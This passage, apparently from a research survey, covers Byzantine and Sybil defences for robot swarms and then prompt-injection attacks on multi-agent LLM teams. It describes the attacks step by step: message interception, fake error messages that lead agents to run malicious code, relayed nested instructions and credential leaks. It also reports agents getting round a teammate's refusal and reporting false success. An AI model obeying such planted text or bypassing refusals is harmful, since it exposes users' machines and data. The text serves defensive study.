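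Here $\beta_i$ is the likelihood that the signal comes from the direction of the sender's claimed position, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the likelihood that senders $i$ and $j$ share a fingerprint. Suppose $\beta_i$ is 0.9 and there is one other sender. If their fingerprints differ and $\gamma_{ij}$ is 0.05, the score is about 0.86. If they match and $\gamma_{ij}$ is 0.95, the score is 0.045. The attacker's genuine identity also gets a low score, because it has the same fingerprint as the fakes.

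In the detection trials a quadrotor listened to ten ground robots in a room of 8 by 10 metres. In some runs one of the ten also posed as two to nine others. The quadrotor treated any sender that scored below 0.5 as a fake. Gil and colleagues compared this with an older method that looks only at the strength of the signal:

| Attacker | Fakes caught, fingerprint | Honest robots rejected, fingerprint | Fakes caught, signal strength | Honest robots rejected, signal strength |
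|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

The scores also improved the robots' performance. In one task, two quadrotors had to position themselves close to the robots they served. They ended up an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions when they treated the fake robots as real, and 0.02 metres away when they weighted each robot by its score. In a delivery task with two real customers and six false ones, a quadrotor flew 41.8 metres when it visited all eight. It flew 12.1 metres when it used the fingerprints, close to the 10.9 metres it would have flown if it had been told which customers were real.

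Reflections make the method work well indoors, so it may do worse in open air. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the quadrotor could mistake an honest robot for a fake if that robot was within about three degrees of the attacker. In the ordinary room, it could tell the two apart even when they were exactly in line. The trials also gave each attacker a single antenna. An attacker who hid five transmitters around a building would presumably get five identities, though that is much harder than inventing five names. Gil and colleagues also assume that the quadrotors are honest.

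*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes a version for robots with only one antenna, which carry small tags that take turns reflecting incoming signals. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that noise makes any such radio check probabilistic. It proposes using digital signatures instead, since all copies of an existing robot would share its signature and a receiver could treat them as one. This handles copied identities with certainty, but somebody must still control who gets a key to stop an attacker from registering new identities.

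### Tokens that liars run out of

A real robot with one name can still lie about what it measures. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, made such lies expensive. Their robots keep a shared ledger, a record of which every robot holds a copy and to which the robots add signed entries in blocks. A majority of the robots has to agree on its contents. A program stored on the ledger collects the robots' reports and handles their tokens by these rules:

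- Sending a report costs 40 tokens.
- Every robot can claim 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the grants soon become rare.
- When the program has as many reports as there are robots, it drops those that differ by more than 20 percentage points from the team's current estimate. It averages the rest to get a new estimate. In the first round there is no earlier estimate, so it averages everything.
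- A robot whose report the program accepts gets its 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the rejected robots paid.

If the program rejects 3 of 16 reports, for example, the other 13 robots divide 120 tokens and gain about 9 each. The three rejected robots have to wait for a free grant before they can report again.

Strobel and colleagues had 24 small wheeled robots estimate what share of a black-and-white tiled floor was white. The true share was 25 per cent. Up to nine of the robots, or 37.5 per cent, were Byzantine and always reported no white tiles. Over five runs for each number of Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points with none and stayed below 2.2 with nine. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and nine zeros would be 15.6 per cent, an error of 9.4 points. The robots took longer to agree when more of them were Byzantine. In simulations with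 up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points.

The ledger was small enough for these simple robots to store. After ten simulated hours with 120 robots, it took up 73.6 megabytes, and each real robot had a 16-gigabyte card. An investigator could also recover the whole history of who reported what from any one surviving robot.

A liar that stays within the tolerance is still refunded, though. If the nine robots had reported 10 per cent, they would have been only 15 points from the truth. The program would have refunded them every time while they held the team's estimate at about 19 per cent. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter liars could get around their rules, and say that operators would have to adapt the program to each task and attack. The result for zeros is also odd. Nine zeros would pull the first average down to about 15.6 per cent,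 which is within 20 points of zero, so the published rule should have accepted them, yet the program rejected the liars in the experiments. The published rule probably leaves out some detail that mattered.

The system can also put honest robots at a disadvantage. In one simulated run, two of the 18 began with poor readings and earned far fewer tokens than the rest. The ledger also depends on a fixed list of members, most of them honest. If robots can join freely, a Sybil attack becomes possible again. New blocks come at least 15 seconds apart, which is fast enough for counting tiles but much too slow for avoiding collisions. Zhao and Pacheco describe work of this kind as proofs of concept, each built around one task, and propose a general framework that operators could adapt to different missions.

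### Accusations and a common blocklist

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) presents a decentralised blocklist protocol for robots, which can sometimes catch each other lying. In the main test, robots follow a moving target and tell each other where they have seen it. A robot accuses a peer if, given the peer's report, it should be able to see the target but doesn't, or if it sees the target somewhere the target could not have reached in time. It also accuses a peer whose successive reports would require the target to move impossibly fast, or whose message would have had to travel faster than the network allows. The accuser signs the accusation, and the other robots pass it on until they all have it.

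When one robot accuses another, a third robot cannot tell which of them is lying. But if honest robots never make mistaken accusations, at least one of the two must be lying. Each robot therefore uses the same calculation, maximum matching, to pick as many accuser-accused pairs as possible without using any robot twice. It then ignores the observations of both robots in each pair.

This limits what liars can gain by accusing honest robots. If a liar accuses five honest robots, all five accusations include the liar, so the calculation can use only one of them, and it blocks the liar and one honest robot. Each blocked pair contains at least one liar, so the team loses at most one honest robot's observations per liar. Two liars that accuse each other may get each other blocked. The blocked honest robots still follow the target and forward other robots' messages.

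The robots can block every liar only if any group of liars is accused by at least as many different honest robots as there are liars in the group. If a single honest robot is the only witness against two liars, and the liars accuse nobody, the robots block the witness and only one of the liars. In a seven-robot example that Wardega and colleagues use to explain the method, the robots block the one honest member that can see the target.

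One simulation had 200 honest robots and 100 Byzantine ones that broadcast false sightings of a target. Within about 400 time steps, every honest robot had blocked all 100 Byzantine robots, and the team then followed the target with almost no error. W-MSR did badly in the same test. With $F = 100$, each robot would have needed at least 201 neighbours, and information about the target could not spread. With $F = 15$, some robots followed the target but others kept following the false sightings. The blocklist also worked when 45 of 145 robots broadcast false times and when 50 of 170 broadcast false positions, though the Byzantine robots caused large errors until the others had blocked them. W-MSR prevents such errors from the first round when its conditions hold.

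With 100 liars, the blocklist could also block up to 100 of the 200 honest robots. The method can go wrong even without an attacker. If a camera fault leads one honest robot to accuse another, both get blocked. An attacker could perhaps cause this on purpose by showing a decoy target to one robot. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work. The method also works only if another robot can contradict the lie. If a hijacked drone reports a wall across a shaft, as in the simulated attacks on exploring drones, and the others turn away, none of them gets close enough to check.

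### What would stop an outsider

These defences make different demands on the team:

| Defence | Number of liars | Identity | What the robots must observe | Largest physical trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSR with a robustness controller | At most $F$, which the operator sets in advance | One name per robot | A quantity they all estimate | 8 drones, 1 liar |
| Radio fingerprints | Any number of invented robots | One transmitter per attacker; honest receivers | The direction of each signal | 2 quadrotors and 10 ground robots |
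| Token ledger | Fewer than half the team | A fixed list of members | A quantity they all estimate | 24 robots, 9 liars |
| Blocklist | Not set in advance | Keys from a trusted authority | Events that contradict the lies | None |

None of the trials included an outsider who alters messages between honest robots, as in the 2023 attack that flipped bits in the messages of trained teams. The ledger and the blocklist would probably have stopped that attack, but only because both require signed messages, which let a robot reject an altered message without tokens or accusations. W-MSR would have helped little, because the robots' coded messages had no largest value to drop, and in one task the listener had only one teammate to hear from.

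Radio fingerprints might expose an outsider who transmits forged messages from somewhere other than the supposed sender's position. Gil and colleagues believe their method could detect such messages, but they did not test this. The method wouldn't help if the attacker controlled a router that relays all the team's traffic, since honest and altered messages would then arrive from the same place.

Signatures are therefore the most direct defence against tampering. Their main difficulty is that distributing keys is hard when robots often join and leave a team, which is why Gil and colleagues avoided them. Signatures also can't restore the original message, so a robot that rejects every altered message is in the same position as one whose radio the attacker has jammed. The blind hunters in the 2023 experiments could not have found their prey in either case.

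Signatures don't help against false satellite signals, but the direction check in the fingerprint method might. If a drone 20 metres away reports a position 10 metres to one side of its true one, its signal arrives about 27 degrees away from the direction of the reported position. The receiver could then ignore the false position, though it would still have to avoid hitting the drone. A blocklist might catch the same error, but it would treat the deceived drone as malicious.

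## Laboratory attacks on teams of language-model agents

A robot running a consensus rule only averages the numbers it receives, so a false number can change the result but can't make the robot switch to another job. An agent built on a language model has no such fixed rule. It decides what to do based on the message, so a false message can change its task as well as its information.

If another agent tells a travel-booking agent that a hotel room costs $90,000 a night, a simple price check would catch it. A message saying that the hotel has changed banks and asking for the deposit to go to a new account is harder to catch, because it contains no out-of-range value and reads like any other message. Hossain and colleagues add that agents often rely on the conversation and the sender's claimed role to judge who sent a message, because most teams don't authenticate messages cryptographically.

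### Rewriting the messages to one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attack they called agent-in-the-middle, in which the attacker intercepts every message on its way to one victim agent and sends the victim the attacker's own text. The attacker can't tamper with any other link, or with any agent's instructions or tools. The attacker knows what task the team is working on, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

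The victim's role limits what the attacker can do directly. An agent that only analyses requirements can't put malicious code into the finished program, so the attacker has to make it write something that leads a later agent to add the code. At each exchange, the attacker's own language model receives the newly intercepted messages, its previous instruction to the victim and the goal of the attack. It evaluates how much the last attempt achieved and writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role.

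He and colleagues built their teams with AutoGen and Camel, two software frameworks for connecting agents, and arranged them in four shapes:

- a chain of three agents, each passing its work to the next;
- a tree with two parents, each of which receives a summary from two children;
- a complete network of three agents that all hear one another;
- a random network of four agents, with new connections for every task.

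The teams answered biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and solved programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The attacker tried either to make the team refuse to help (a denial-of-service attack) or to make it behave in a particular way (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks on multiple-choice questions aimed to move the answer four letters along, so that A became E. On programming problems, they aimed to add a function that scans the names of all the files in the computer's user folders.

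The refusal attack succeeded in 63.8 to 99.3 per cent of trials, depending on the framework, shape and task. The targeted attack ranged from 40.7 to 98.5 per cent. With AutoGen, its success rates were:

| Task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| MMLU, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
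| MBPP | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |

The chain did worst on multiple-choice questions because no other agent in it could correct the victim. Only the first agent receives the question, and the victim is the second. The last agent, which gives the answer, receives messages only from the victim and never sees the question. In the complete network, the other agents have the question and can object.

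MMLU questions have four options, A to D, and a successful attack always produced a letter that wasn't an option. A one-line check on the final answer would have caught every case, but even the most resistant team gave an invalid letter about two times in five. The team's shape made much less difference on the programming problems. He and colleagues suggest that agents rarely resisted the extra function because the solution still worked with it.

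The timing of the attack also affected its success. In AutoGen's complete network, the success rate on biology questions rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent when the victim was the third agent to speak instead of the second. In the tree, it rose from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent when the victim was a parent instead of a child. Discussion therefore helped against the attack mainly when another agent could still reply. The tone of the attacker's instructions mattered too. In the complete network, the mildest of three styles succeeded 13.6 per cent of the time, while the most forceful, which claimed expertise and presented its demands as non-negotiable, succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time.

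He and colleagues then attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two published systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT's agents work in a chain with no step for checking or correction, and the targeted attack succeeded in 75.7 to 100 per cent of trials, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 60.1 to 69.3 per cent of trials against the programmer and 45.4 to 55.9 per cent against the chief technology officer, but never against the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, and these last two agents take no part in the coding phase. This suggests that an operator can protect a channel by restricting its purpose, even if the messages are still prose.

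All of these agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and tested it on Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was still very effective on programming problems, succeeding every time with Gemma 4 in all four AutoGen shapes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded against MetaGPT on 90 per cent of HumanEval problems and all MBPP problems.

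The ranking of the shapes did not hold up, however. These are the success rates on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 4:

| Shape | AutoGen | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.1% | 89.8% |
| Tree | 57.9% | 1.4% |
| Complete | 83.7% | 26.6% |
| Random | 78.2% | 3.1% |

The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Lun and colleagues used a wider range of science questions and counted any answer that the manipulation made wrong. But both columns of this table use the same model, questions and attack, yet the chain is the safest shape in one and by far the most dangerous in the other. An operator can't judge a team's resistance from a diagram of who talks to whom, because the way a framework words and passes on messages apparently matters at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the repeat doesn't show how the strongest current models would perform.

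### A false error message that gets code run

Control-flow hijacking requires no access to the messages. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe a typical case:

1. A user asks a team to show what is in a file, such as a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The file contains text that imitates an error report from the computer. According to this text, the agent lacks permission to view the file and has to run it as a program to gain access.
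4. The reading agent passes the error on to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator looks for a way to finish the user's task and tells another agent, which can run code, to run the file.
6. The program in the file gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The attack relies on the difference between a team's data, such as the contents of a file, and its metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent works next, a sequence of decisions called the control flow. The planted text is data that looks like metadata. When the agent that reads this text repeats it, the text comes from a trusted member of the team, which makes that agent a confused deputy.

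Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT with few changes to their default settings. They tried three of AutoGen's several ways of choosing the next agent. In the main experiment, a web page led the agents to download a file and run it. The researchers used three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials of each combination. They altered the code-running agent so that it recorded the attack instead of carrying it out.

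| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The attack often worked. The paper gives average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent for the five systems, but the figures in the table average about 49 to 77 per cent. Triedman and colleagues also seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files.

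The Round-Robin results are surprising because the agents take turns in a fixed order and the attacker can't reroute anything. The attack evidently works without an orchestrator that picks the wrong agent. It may be enough for the agent that can run code to take its turn after the false error enters the shared history.

Three older prompt injections succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials in the systems for which the paper reports a result. An ordinary injection typically orders a model to drop its task and do something else. Here, the agent that reads the page usually can't run code, so obeying the order would achieve nothing unless it got another agent to help. The false error leaves the user's task in place and describes an obstacle to it. The reading agent's job includes reporting obstacles to the orchestrator, which is meant to find a way round them.

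*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with two other attacks designed for single agents. These succeeded in 37 to 77 per cent of trials against single agents, but never made any of three multi-agent systems carry out a harmful action. In one case a malicious pop-up fooled the web-browsing agent, but its instruction did not spread to the other agents.

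A model's refusals gave little protection against the false error. When a user directly asked teams using GPT-4o to run the malicious program, they refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it. The same teams ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of the hijacking trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead.

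Another experiment supports the same conclusion. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), *The Dark Side of LLMs* found a success rate of 41.2 per cent for direct prompt injection and 82.4 per cent for attacks that exploit trust between agents. These percentages match 7 and 14 out of 17, so they probably count vulnerable models rather than successful attempts.

When a single page held both the false error and the program, the attack's average success rates against AutoGen dropped to about 20 per cent. A screenshot of the main attack page still worked in 27 to 36 per cent of trials. The screenshot contained no machine-readable text, so a filter that searches only a page's text would miss it.

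*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested newer models than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, using a different attack designed to make agents leak their user's credentials. The attack succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of trials on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little difference between single agents and teams. GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in only 40 per cent of trials overall, but a team of GPT-5.4 agents with no added defences did so in 92 per cent. Single GPT-5.4 agents must therefore have leaked credentials much less often than that team.

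### Passing an instruction through the team

In many teams, the agents that can delete files or run commands never read anything from outside the team. Liang and colleagues looked for a way to reach them through the agents that do read outside material. Their attacker can plant text or images where one of these exposed agents will find them. It can also send the team questions and read its final answers, but it can't see the messages between agents.

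The attacker first maps the team by sending a harmless question with a survey form attached, and asking every agent to fill in its name and role and pass the form on. The attacker uses similar forms to find out where each agent's input comes from and where its output goes. A language model then combines the answers from several rounds into a map. Across five network shapes and three frameworks, these maps had an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping a team's structure secret is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can query the team.

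The attacker then chooses a route from an exposed agent to a powerful one, using a model of how contamination spreads. Each agent $i$ has a level of contamination $T_i$ between 0 and 1, which changes in each round according to

$$T_i(t) = T_i(t-1) + \big(1 - T_i(t-1)\big)\Big(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j T_j(t-1)\Big)^p,$$

where the sum covers the $n_i$ agents that send messages to agent $i$, and $p$, which is greater than 1, weakens faint contamination. Suppose $p$ is 1.4 and an agent hears from one fully contaminated agent and one clean one. Its level is $0.5^{1.4}$, or about 0.38, after one round and 0.61 after two.

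This resembles consensus averaging, except that an agent's contamination can never fall, so the model does not allow for an honest colleague correcting a mistake. In experiments, the model predicted fairly well which agents would be more contaminated, but somewhat overestimated how contaminated they would be. Liang and colleagues attribute this to meaning lost as agents rephrase messages, though the lack of corrections in the model may also have contributed.

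Finally, the attacker packs the instruction in nested layers. Each layer suits the role of one agent on the route and tells that agent to pass the remaining layers to the next. The attacker encodes the inner layers so that agents are less likely to reword them.

Liang and colleagues tried the attack on teams running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, with 50 runs of every combination of framework, team shape, model, task and goal. The attack succeeded in 42 to 78 per cent of runs with irrelevant but harmless instructions, and in 40 to 72 per cent with harmful ones, such as instructions to delete files. Without the map, an attacker who told the exposed agent to spread the instruction everywhere usually succeeded in about 20 per cent of runs with harmless instructions and less than 10 per cent with harmful ones.

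Chains and densely connected networks resisted this attack best, although chains had been the weakest shape in He and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues rewrote messages one step before the end of their chain, so the false text had to get past only one more agent. In this attack, the instruction had to pass through several agents in a row, any of which could drop or reword it. A long chain may therefore protect against a web page at one end but not against someone who controls a link near the other.

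The attack also worked on two popular open-source applications, GPT-Researcher, which writes research reports, and TradingAgents, which analyses investments. Liang and colleagues set up ten scenarios for each and succeeded in 17 of the 20. The attacker could revise its text up to ten times per scenario and needed four rounds on average, so the 85 per cent success rate is per scenario, not per attempt.

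In two of the three failures, the system saved the planted text to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed agent received mostly prices and technical indicators, and preprocessing turned the input into a table of numbers, which left little room for an instruction. This supports the lesson from ChatDev that a narrow channel is harder to abuse.

### Finding the links that matter most

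An operator who can't check every message needs to know which links would do the most damage if corrupted. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MESA* by running a task normally, then again with the messages on one link replaced by plausible but false information. They counted an attack as successful if a team that had been right was now wrong. They tested every link in eight network shapes this way, using five open-weight models of modest size.

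The results depended heavily on what each agent knew. In a customer-service team, one agent could see the purchase records, another could see the returns policy, and a supervisor made the decision. If an attacker altered the records agent's message, the supervisor could approve a refund that the company should have refused, because no other agent had seen the records. The average success rate per link was about 35 per cent in a chain and 10 per cent in a fully connected network. In a debate where every agent had the same question, the rate was at most 7 per cent, whatever the shape of the network.

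Successful attacks were also concentrated on a few links. In the customer-service teams, the worst 20 per cent of links accounted for 59 per cent of them.

Testing every link in this way is slow, so Li and colleagues designed a score that predicts which links are most vulnerable without staging any attacks. It gives equal weight to eight measurements. Six describe a link's place in the network, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents run through it. The other two measure how much the team's accuracy drops when the researchers remove the link or replace its messages with empty filler. The top tenth of links by this score accounted for 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5 per cent for a random tenth. A perfect ranking, based on the attacks themselves, would have reached 39.6 per cent.

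Attackers can use the same score to choose which links to corrupt. When Li and colleagues corrupted two links at once, the attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the highest-ranked pair, 35 per cent with a random pair and about 26 per cent with the lowest-ranked pair. An operator who ranks links this way should probably keep the ranking secret.

### Why teammates miss a bad message

In most of these experiments, at least one honest agent could have stopped the attack by checking. One reason agents don't check may be that they treat the overall result as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on writing a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. On average, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the patients who had sepsis, by about 24 percentage points. The teams were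 less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients and to fix it, and these three differences statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap.

That study had no attacker and used only Claude models, so it doesn't directly show how teams handle false messages. But an agent that leaves the safety of the finished program to others may well also assume that someone has checked the messages it receives.

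### Who could carry out these attacks

The attackers in these studies need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-middle | Control over every message to one agent | Someone who runs or has broken into a service that relays the messages |
| Control-flow hijacking | A file or page that the team will open, and an agent that can run code | Anyone who can publish a page or send an attachment |
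| Spread from an exposed agent | The same kind of foothold, plus a way to question the team | A customer of a public service |

Agent-in-the-middle is the hardest of these attacks to set up. If all the agents run inside one program on one computer, their messages never cross a network, and an attacker who can rewrite them already controls the computer. If the agents run on separate machines, ordinary encryption keeps out an eavesdropper on the network.

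Lun and colleagues explain that the realistic place for such an attack is a gateway or message broker that connects agents belonging to different organisations. Such a service has to decrypt each message before forwarding it, so a dishonest employee or an intruder there could read and change the text. That attacker might also be stronger than the one He and colleagues tested, because a broker may carry the whole team's messages, not just one victim's. Signatures that the receiving agent checks for itself would reveal the changes.

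Control-flow hijacking is much easier. The attacker can publish the page and wait, without needing to know which team will visit it. The outcome then depends on how the operator has set up the team. A team without a code-running agent can't run the program, and a team inside an isolated container exposes only what is in the container, which may include passwords and emails. On Crew AI, a variant that collected a user's personal details and sent them to the attacker succeeded in 3 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on the models and on whether the malicious text came from a web page or a local file.

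Liang and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming access that real attackers seldom have, but their own attacker must be able to question the team. This access is realistic for a public chatbot but much less so for a company's internal team. If the application is open source, an attacker could install a copy and study it at leisure.

The MESA experiments come closest to measuring how much access matters. Li and colleagues sorted the links in their customer-service teams by what an attacker would need to influence them. Attacks on links from internal agents, such as the supervisor, were often the most damaging and succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in a ring-shaped network, but they require an attacker to compromise an agent or intercept and alter its messages. Attacks succeeded 5 to 18 per cent of the time on links that carry a customer's own words or records that a customer can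 edit. The records were more dangerous than the customer's words because other agents treated database reports as fact but were more sceptical of what customers told them.

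## Tests of defences for teams of language-model agents

### Warnings and "vaccines"

The defence that takes the least effort is to change what the agents read before they start work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A manager called Atlas assigned work on improving a porous material, five specialists did research, design and analysis, and an agent called Deng wrote the code for a laboratory robot.

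Once the team was at work, the researchers sent one specialist a message meant to make the robot mix chemicals that explode. They never started with Deng, which would probably have obeyed at once, before the instruction could spread. In one run, Faraday told Curie that a customer urgently needed the mixture and described the reaction as a way to neutralise the chemicals. Curie told Atlas, Atlas told Deng to get the robot ready, and Deng ran the code. The agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter searching for the original text would have missed it.

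The researchers tested two warnings and two "vaccines", which were false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. One warning told all agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the other also told them to alert their colleagues. In both vaccines, Atlas had asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address, and the agent had refused. In the active version, the agent had also warned the others.

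To measure the cost, Peigné and colleagues gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how often they complied.

| Defence | Explosions in 180 runs | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 87% |
| Warning to be alert | 23 | 52% |
| Warning to be alert and tell others | 22 | 61% |
| Vaccine, refusal only | 30 | 88% |
| Vaccine, refusal and alert | 18 | 88% |

The active vaccine more than halved explosions, though over half of that improvement came from one of the five models, GPT-4o mini. There were 18 explosions with this vaccine and 22 with a warning, a gap too small to show that the vaccine is safer. The difference in cooperation is much clearer. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests that the agents accepted fell from 92 per cent to 26 per cent with one and 17 per cent with the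 other. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the warnings made explosions more common.

Peigné and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and cooperation, but by their own measure the vaccines barely reduced cooperation. That measure is rough, since a good agent should sometimes question an odd request. The attacks were also simple. The researchers used 12 malicious messages and did not adapt them to the defences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vaccines would work against an attacker who knew about the false memory and wrote a request that didn't resemble it.

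### Four measures in one pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, put most of their defences outside the model, so that persuasive text can't disable them. They built a team of six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and five others that retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They assume an attacker who controls some of what the agents read but none of the agents.

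They tested 14 routes for prompt injection:

- Three go through the user's input. The text overrides the orchestrator's instructions, imitates a system message or redefines the task.
- Four go through tools. The attacker plants instructions in documents, in responses from outside services, in extra data fields or in the descriptions of the tools themselves.
- Four go from agent to agent. An agent's output contains an instruction, imitates a system message, asks for work from an agent outside the intended path, or is so long that it pushes the receiver's own instructions out of the text it can process.
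- Three exploit the orchestrator's coordination. It sends work to the wrong agent, combines results that include a false one, or never ends a job that has gone wrong.

Each route had 50 attack texts. Poisoned documents worked best, at 48 per cent, and redefining the task worked worst, at 16 per cent. These rates are the highest among three models from 2024, so they overstate the risk for a team that uses only one of them. The defences had these effects on the average success rate:

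| Defence | User input | Tools | Agent to agent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four measures | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

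With signing, each message carries a signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. Receivers set unsigned messages aside.

Cleaning means checking every message that enters or leaves an agent. A program checks each message for the expected structure and length, and a small classifier looks for text that gives orders rather than information. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3 per cent of harmless messages. A typical job in this team involves 15 messages, so if the errors are independent and the classifier checks each message once, about 30 per cent of ordinary jobs would have at least one false alarm.

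The infrastructure can limit tools by role, so that the retrieval agent can search documents but not run code, whatever instructions it receives. In the tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It reduced injection through tools only from 43 to 34 per cent, because an attacker can still misuse the tools that belong to that role.

The anomaly detector uses a map of which agents normally message which others, and flags unusual recipients, volumes and sequences. It caught 84 per cent of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination. It had little effect on attacks through poisoned documents, because an agent that reads one may still send an ordinary-looking message to its usual recipient.

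Paul and Nandy report that all four measures together cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The rates in the bottom row of the table average 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of routes, so one of the published figures must be wrong, though the improvement is large either way. The measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

### Signing a message from a fooled agent

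The effect of signing is harder to explain, because a retrieval agent fooled by a poisoned filing still puts a valid signature on the instruction it passes to the orchestrator.

Signing helps when text is attributed to a false source. If the filing contains a line that looks like an order from the compliance agent, the orchestrator can see that only the retrieval agent signed the message. A receiver could also use the provenance record to refuse any order that originated in a document, no matter how many honest agents had passed it on. But this requires a rule about which sources may give orders, and Paul and Nandy describe only a signature check.

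Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. They credit signing with stopping three of the four agent-to-agent routes. The fourth, flooding the receiver with text, worked 28 per cent of the time without the defence. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on flooding, the average success rate across the four would have been 7 per cent, not 2.8. So signing apparently stopped most of the flooding too, although a long message from a genuine agent has a valid signature. Perhaps the researchers inserted the test messages into the channel without signatures, and the receivers rejected them for that reason. If so, the 91 per cent reduction shows that signing stops forged messages, which is useful, but not that it stops messages from a genuine agent that has been fooled.

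It is also odd that cleaning had no effect on agent-to-agent injection, since the classifier examines those messages too. Until someone repeats the test with agents that sign even the messages they are tricked into writing, the figures for cleaning and limited tools probably better indicate how much protection an operator would gain against planted text.

### Teams without a central planner

Paul and Nandy's team of agents has one orchestrator and one operator, who can install the same checks everywhere. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose agents belong to different operators. A user gives the task to one agent, which does what it can, decides what remains and passes that to another agent of its choice. This continues until an agent decides the work is complete and returns the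 answer. No agent sees the whole plan in advance.

The researchers used AgentNet, an existing system of this kind, with four agents. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none of them can solve a task alone. In each trial, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. It could send any message, delay its work or refuse to do it, but it couldn't forge messages from others or see what they sent each other.

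Laws and colleagues tried 13 attacks on two models, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol and the smaller, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B:

| What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of otherwise correct tasks that fail** | | |
| Returns a false answer | 100% | 100% |
| Tells another agent to return a false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
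| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Alters the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |
| **Input tokens, compared with normal** | | |
| Always chooses the least capable colleague | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| Pads the task with filler | 7.7× | 1.5× |
| Declares itself coordinator | 5.8× | 4.1× |
| **Share of private information leaked** | | |
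| Asks one agent for its memories of past tasks | 94% | 55% |
| Asks every agent for its memories | 93% | 55% |
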